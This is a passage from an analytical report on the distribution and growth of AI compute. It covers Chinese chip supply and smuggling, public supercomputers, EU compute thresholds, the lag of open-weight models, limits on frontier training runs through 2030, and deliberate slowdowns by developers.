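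These calculations assume that the chips work well together for months. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

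Meituan's chips could supply enough raw compute for what it claims. Kimi K2, which also has a trillion parameters, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If each of Meituan's chips is half as fast as an H100 and runs at only 10% utilisation, 50,000 of them could perform that much computation in a week. The harder part is keeping the software and the links between chips stable.

Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that in September 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet orders in China. This supports the common objection that export controls give Huawei a captive market and the revenue to improve its products.

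### Smuggled and rented chips

The 5% excludes chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI cites a very uncertain estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached the country this way in 2024. Press reports suggest at least tens of thousands more for 2025. This adds perhaps a tenth to China's total, so it does little to close the national gap. But 100,000 H100s in one place would have more computing power than Horinger.

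Legal sales could matter far more. In April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export the H200 to China. This chip has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a case in which China gets three million H200s in a year. That is three times what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, and more than the think tank expects China to be able to make itself until 2028 or 2029. The think tank argues for keeping the export controls for this reason.

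Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that the rules set no customer caps on remote access, even to Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, and that nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much capacity Chinese customers use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* proposes requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks do. Until a requirement like that exists, the 5% is a reasonable estimate of the compute Chinese companies own, but only a lower limit on what they can use.

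### Countries with no large AI data centre

Most countries can get frontier-scale compute only by renting it from abroad. Synergy Research Group estimates that the United States has 55% of the world's hyperscale data centre capacity, up from 52% three years earlier, according to CIO Dive. That figure covers all kinds of computing, and the US share of AI capacity is probably higher.

Some governments are encouraging investment in data centres at home. Nvidia calls these projects "sovereign AI", and sales to them made up about 15% of its AI sales in 2025. According to Epoch AI, companies seem to own most of the hardware. A government that supports such a project therefore gains data centres on its territory, but not necessarily a say in how they are used.

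People in a country without AI data centres can still use AI models over the internet. Hospitals, banks and public agencies have the most difficulty, because they may have to keep their data within the country or region. Anthropic is adding capacity in Asia and Europe for these customers, and says it will choose democratic countries with suitable laws and secure supply chains. These criteria may be sensible, but a private company decides which countries meet them.

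### What universities and public bodies can use

Governments run large computers for researchers. The table compares three of them with two training runs, a frontier run of 10²⁷ FLOP and a smaller one of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about half of GPT-4's training compute. The figures assume that one project has the whole machine and achieves 40% of its peak 8-bit performance.

| Public computer | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
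|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier (Oak Ridge, US) | Nearly 38,000 AMD MI250X | 7,300 | 20 days | 5.5 years |
| JUPITER (Jülich, Germany, part of an EU scheme) | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 24,000 | 6 days | 20 months |
| Isambard-AI (Bristol, UK) | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | 5,400 | 27 days | 7 years |

JUPITER and Isambard-AI opened in 2025, and Frontier is older. The United States also has a pilot scheme, the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on several public machines and on capacity that companies donate.

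Public supercomputers also serve climate science, physics and medicine, so no project gets a whole machine for years, and public researchers can't reproduce the largest commercial runs. They could still train a very capable model. Half a percent of JUPITER for a year would provide about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used. A university group would probably find it harder to get the engineers and pay for the experiments that come before such a run than to get the compute.

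### What it costs to enter, and who decides

A new company that wants to compete at the frontier needs a great deal of money before it has any customers. The start-up Reflection AI has agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for compute through 2029, or $6.3 billion in total (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, $150 million a month rents between 70,000 and 140,000 H100-equivalents. If Reflection used them all for one 90-day run, it could reach 4 to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range that runs from just under Grok 4's training compute to just under GPT-6 Astra's. That would leave no compute for experiments, which take up most of the R&D compute at the companies that have disclosed the breakdown. OpenAI planned to spend nearly 30 times as much on compute in 2026.

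A company that can afford compute still needs the owner to agree to provide it. Earlier in 2026, Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, he changed his mind after spending time with the company's staff, because "no one set off my evil detector". Anthropic got the deal, but its access to one of the world's largest clusters depended partly on Musk's impression of a few of its staff.

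Anthropic reached the frontier while owning almost no chips. Renting spares a new developer the cost of its own data centre. Four of the five hyperscalers (all but Meta) rent out chips, as do dozens of smaller clouds. SpaceX rented to Anthropic, and Google sells compute to both Anthropic and OpenAI, even though all four companies compete. So far, concentrated ownership has made these developers dependent on their rivals but has not shut them out. That could change if compute becomes so scarce that owners need all of it themselves.

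### Compute thresholds as a tool for oversight

Concentration also makes AI easier to regulate. A training run that occupies 100,000 chips is hard to hide, few companies can attempt one, and the developer knows roughly how much compute the run will use before it starts. A regulator can therefore identify the models that deserve attention before anyone tests them.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and requires the developer to assess and reduce the risks. Very few models exceeded this threshold when the EU chose it, but Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by mid-2025.

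A higher threshold only delays the problem. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP, a level that Grok 3 was the first to exceed, in February 2025:

| Scenario | Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
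| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

The count for 2027 may be nearer the conservative end, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. But a regulator could face more cases than the table shows, because Epoch AI counts only notable models. It also treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3.

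At the rental prices above, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs $5–10 million and occupies about 1,600 H100-equivalents for three months. Isambard-AI could finish it in four weeks. Runs at the EU's threshold are therefore no longer limited to the few companies that can afford 10²⁷ FLOP.

A threshold that rises with the frontier would keep the number of models above it manageable. In Epoch AI's median scenario, developers release only 11 notable models in 2030 that were trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. But a model could then fall below the threshold because a competitor had trained a bigger one, even though it was no safer than before.

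Thresholds also miss capable models, because developers keep needing less compute for the same result. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, matching a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 takes about 4 × 10²³ FLOP three years later. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is among the strongest open-weight models, and its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold, though later training may have pushed the total above it. Magic then matched the base version of that model with about a fiftieth of the compute. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 would have fallen below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

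Extra reasoning time can also make a model more capable, but the EU rule counts only training compute. If two companies ran the same model and one used a hundred times as much inference compute per question, the rule would apply to both in the same way.

Under EU law, a developer above the compute threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. Used this way, the threshold works fairly well for choosing which developers to examine first, but it would be a poor measure of danger by itself. It also depends on developers reporting their compute honestly, because outside estimates for undisclosed runs can be wrong by a factor of three or more.

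Monitoring chips may work better than counting FLOP. Leading developers will still need very large fleets of chips to run experiments and serve customers, however efficient their final training runs become, and a handful of companies own most of those fleets. The customer checks that ChinaTalk proposes would make those owners the point of control. Smaller clusters could escape these checks, especially if developers learn to train frontier models across many scattered sites. So far, they have shown they can do this only on a much smaller scale.

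### How much do open-weight models make up for?

The quality of the models anyone can download is the best evidence that concentrated compute hasn't shut everyone else out. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and slightly wider than in October 2025.

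Later measurements of the lag range from three to seven months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports a longer lag in cybersecurity for the leading open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

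A model can score well on benchmarks and still do poorly in real work, but customers seem to find open-weight models useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for other companies, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March.

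Most of the top open-weight models come from Chinese companies with a small fraction of the leaders' compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about a hundredth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, so if capability depended only on training compute, a hundredfold difference would put DeepSeek's model nearly three years behind. Followers do better than that because they can copy methods the leaders have already tested, and some train on the leaders' output.

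This also limits how far open-weight models can offset the concentration of compute. Followers depend on the leaders' work, so the short lag doesn't show that a company with little compute could take the lead. The comparison also covers only released models, and leading developers have stronger unreleased ones. Open-weight developers could also stop publishing their best work, and users have no way to make them continue.

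For people who only want to use a capable model, a few months' delay matters little, and the compute is affordable. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fits in the memory of 20 H100s, which together cost $30 to $60 an hour to rent. The delay matters more in cybersecurity. If attackers can get a new closed model as soon as it comes out, a defender who relies on open-weight models may have to wait half a year for one as good.

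## How long can frontier training compute keep growing?

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, would probably be feasible by then.

### Four limits for 2030

The analysis estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow. It assumed that a run lasts two to nine months and that one developer can use 10–40% of the available power or chips for it.

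| Constraint | What one run could use by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips. To estimate the power needed, it started with Llama 3.1 405B, whose cluster required 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit numbers to double the work done per watt, and runs to last three times as long:

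**27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW**

On the supply side, it expected US data centres to have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030. The leading company would control a third of that and put 80% of its share, about 8 gigawatts, into one run.

The 30-gigawatt estimate now looks far too low. The AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 already need about that much power, and Epoch AI finds that 72% of global compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. That share needs more than 20 gigawatts, so the US total probably passed 30 gigawatts during 2026. But the estimate of the leading company's share was too high. OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and developers put far less than 80% of their chips into a final training run.

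A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 32 million H100-equivalents three months, or about 11 million nine months. If energy efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, the three-month run would need about 11 gigawatts in early 2030 and the nine-month run about 3.6 gigawatts. The nine-month run could fit on one very large campus, but the three-month run would need several.

Data and latency look like tighter limits than the table suggests. The run needs more text than the estimated public stock contains, and it is ten times the size at which H100 networks start to slow the chips down.

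### Is growth on the path?

Going from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 to 2 × 10²⁹ in mid-2030 takes a 400-fold increase in five years:

**400^(1/5) ≈ 3.3 times a year**

That is slower than the 4.3-fold yearly growth that Our World in Data reports for notable models since 2010, but the largest known run has fallen behind even this slower rate. At the slower rate, it would have reached about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, but the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is less than half that. The record grew only about 1.7-fold a year between the two models.

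| Yearly growth from GPT-6 Astra onwards | When a run reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 5-fold | Start of 2030 |
| 4-fold | Mid-2030 |
| 3.3-fold | Early 2031 |
| 2.5-fold | Mid-2032 |
| 1.7-fold | Late 2036 |

The gap is small enough that an error in the estimates or an undisclosed run could explain it. A shortage of chips doesn't explain it, because Colossus 2 could now complete 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about three weeks. The 2024 analysis covered only what would be technically feasible, with the actual size of runs depending on whether developers were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers have invested the money, but they have used most of the chips for other things.

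### Why longer runs stop paying

Developers have increased training compute partly by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier language model training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile.

The reason is that a developer largely commits to its chips and methods when a run begins. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and hardware gives 35% more performance per dollar, a run that starts a year later gets about four times as much out of each dollar of chip time (3 × 1.35 = 4.05). For a model due on a fixed date, a longer run gets more chip time but has to start earlier, with worse methods and hardware. With the length measured in years, its effective compute is proportional to:

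**length × 4.05^(−length)**

Epoch AI's median estimate is that the benefit of a longer training run peaks at 8.6 months. A three-month run achieves 67% of the maximum, a six-month or one-year run 94%, and an 18-month run only 70%. A developer that trains for 18 months could therefore lose to a competitor that starts a year later.

The limit on run length depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months. The trend in run length reaches the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute slows from fivefold to about 3.6-fold (5 ÷ 1.4).

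Developers could make up for this by building clusters faster, spreading a run over more sites, or adding new chips partway through. OpenAI may also have more time left than the trend implies. If GPT-6 Astra trained for 54 to 109 days, as its chip count suggests, OpenAI's next run could be at least twice as long before reaching the limit.

### Bigger projects take longer to build

Each increase in scale also takes longer to arrange. Epoch AI estimates how long a developer has to wait for compute at different levels of investment:

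| What has to happen first | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

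Overall, the lead time grows by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute. The returns are too uncertain for investors to order everything at once. When OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to pay for one step, see how much money the resulting models make, and then decide on the next. Longer lead times delay each decision, and the delays add up. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves the date to about 2035.

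So far, investors haven't waited. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, faster than the trend that lead times were supposed to slow. Some sites are also ahead of the schedule Epoch AI assumed. It expected Meta's Hyperion to pass 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, and now expects this by January 2028. The argument about lead times is stronger for chip factories, which nobody has found a way to build in a few months. Even Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because developers can put a larger share of their chips into them.

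### Leading developers are outgrowing the industry

OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the industry that supplies them, which can't go on indefinitely. In Epoch AI's example, their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, so a combined share of 20% grows by a third annually. After five years it is:

**20% × (4 ÷ 3)⁵ ≈ 84%**

They would have all of it after about five and a half years. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year, as recent chip sales suggest, they would reach that point in less than three and a half years from the end of 2025, or around mid-2029. In practice, their growth would slow earlier because Google, Meta and others also need chips.

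After that, the two companies could keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the whole industry did the same. With chips improving by 49% a year, total spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold annually, from $1 trillion in 2027 to $7 trillion in 2029, or roughly 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

A single training run could keep growing for longer than the developer's fleet of chips, because it can take a larger share of that fleet. GPT-6 Astra used about 250,000 H100-equivalents, probably less than a tenth of what OpenAI had by mid-2026. If OpenAI's fleet grew only 2.5-fold a year from its 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it would reach about 68 million at the end of 2029. Half of those could do a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in three months. If the fleet only doubled each year, it would reach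 28 million, and the same run would take 40% of them for nine months. The 2030 forecast could therefore still hold if growth in chip supply slowed considerably, but only if a developer were willing to take that many chips away from research and customers.

### Customers want the same chips

That choice is getting more expensive because demand for tokens at current prices is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing only 3.4-fold. Epoch AI estimated that capacity by calculating how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce with the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000, which are typical of long agentic tasks. Epoch AI estimated demand at 200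 million to 4 billion tokens a second. If the highest estimate is right, demand may already exceed capacity for long requests and would catch up with capacity for short ones around mid-2027.

The demand figures are rough because they come from indirect evidence, such as Google's published token counts and usage by Apple and Meta employees, and nobody knows the models' average size. Supply may also be growing faster. If it keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, the rate Li measured for agentic work, the date for short requests will be about six months later. Demand also can't grow tenfold for long at a constant price, because customers' spending would have to grow tenfold too. Epoch AI expects the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

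Paying customers are waiting for every chip that a long training run uses. By May 2026, the price of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year. Anthropic was limiting its customers' usage that spring, and a larger training run would have meant even tighter limits.

### The case for continued growth

Revenue from customers also pays for more chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Tripling every quarter would mean 80-fold growth in a year, which is almost certainly unsustainable, but much slower growth can still support a large expansion. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, and its computing power about 3.5-fold a year as chips become more efficient.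 The slowdown in compute growth is therefore more likely after 2027 than before.

Forecasts that assumed rapid growth have also done well on the supply of chips. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, worked out the compute behind the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027:

| Quantity | Forecast of April 2025 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold |
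| World AI compute, end of 2026 | 40 million | About 50 million at current growth |
| Leading company's compute costs, 2026 | $40 billion | About $50 billion planned by OpenAI |
| Leading company's revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | Annualised rate of $47 billion at Anthropic by May |
| Largest training run by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |
| Largest training run by March 2027 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by September 2026 |

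Dean slightly underestimated chips and money but overestimated the size of the largest training run by a factor of eight. Dean assumed that the leading company would use 40% of its compute, or about 650,000 H100-equivalents, to train one model for eight months. OpenAI later trained GPT-6 Astra on fewer than half that many, probably for two to four months. Undisclosed runs may explain some of the difference.

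In the same forecast, growth in chip production would slow after 2027 from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year, because AI would already be using so many of the world's advanced wafers. With chips improving 1.35-fold a year, the computing power produced would then grow about 1.7-fold a year, well below today's 2.5-fold.

AI-assisted research could make up for slower growth in hardware. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says AI companies have for years used their models to speed up calculations on their chips and write code that filters training data (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If AI eventually does most of the research, algorithmic efficiency might improve much faster than threefold a year.

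But if much of that progress depends on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, efficiency might stop improving when training runs stop growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this weakens the case for AI research speeding itself up without more hardware, but thinks the effect is small. AI companies probably measure progress every few months, and runs grow too little in that time for scale to inflate the measured gains much. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

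### Limits that developers choose

Developers may also slow down on purpose. In November 2026, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay gives it time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No safety or security incident prompted the delay, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies have to slow down enough to build it safely.

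Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Restricting how companies use their models and chips for research would have more effect in the same group's modelling. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to develop the next one. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers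 can keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of compute that companies spend on making models more capable. It roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

All these figures come from one family of models with very uncertain inputs, so the ranking of the measures is more believable than the number of days. If the ranking is right, the compute available for research affects the pace of AI progress more than the size and timing of the largest pretraining run do.

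Altman said a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### What would a slowdown stop?

Compute would keep growing even if spending grew more slowly. Suppose the world has 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, 30 million of them added that year, and annual spending then stays flat. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, the same spending would add 45 million in 2027, 67 million in 2028 and 99 million in 2029. The total would then be about 260 million, five times the 2026 figure. Expensive memory could lower that total, but Epoch AI also sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029.

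Existing abilities would also keep getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, and much of the decline comes from better methods. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year with 2.5-fold annual growth in training compute. It would still grow threefold a year if training compute stopped growing.

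Efficiency might not keep tripling, though, because researchers need compute to find and test new methods. With fewer chips than they expected, they would have to run fewer or smaller experiments. Abilities that depend on very large runs would also come later. If training compute grows 2.5-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level instead of fivefold, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would come about a year later, and one of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP about two and a half years later.
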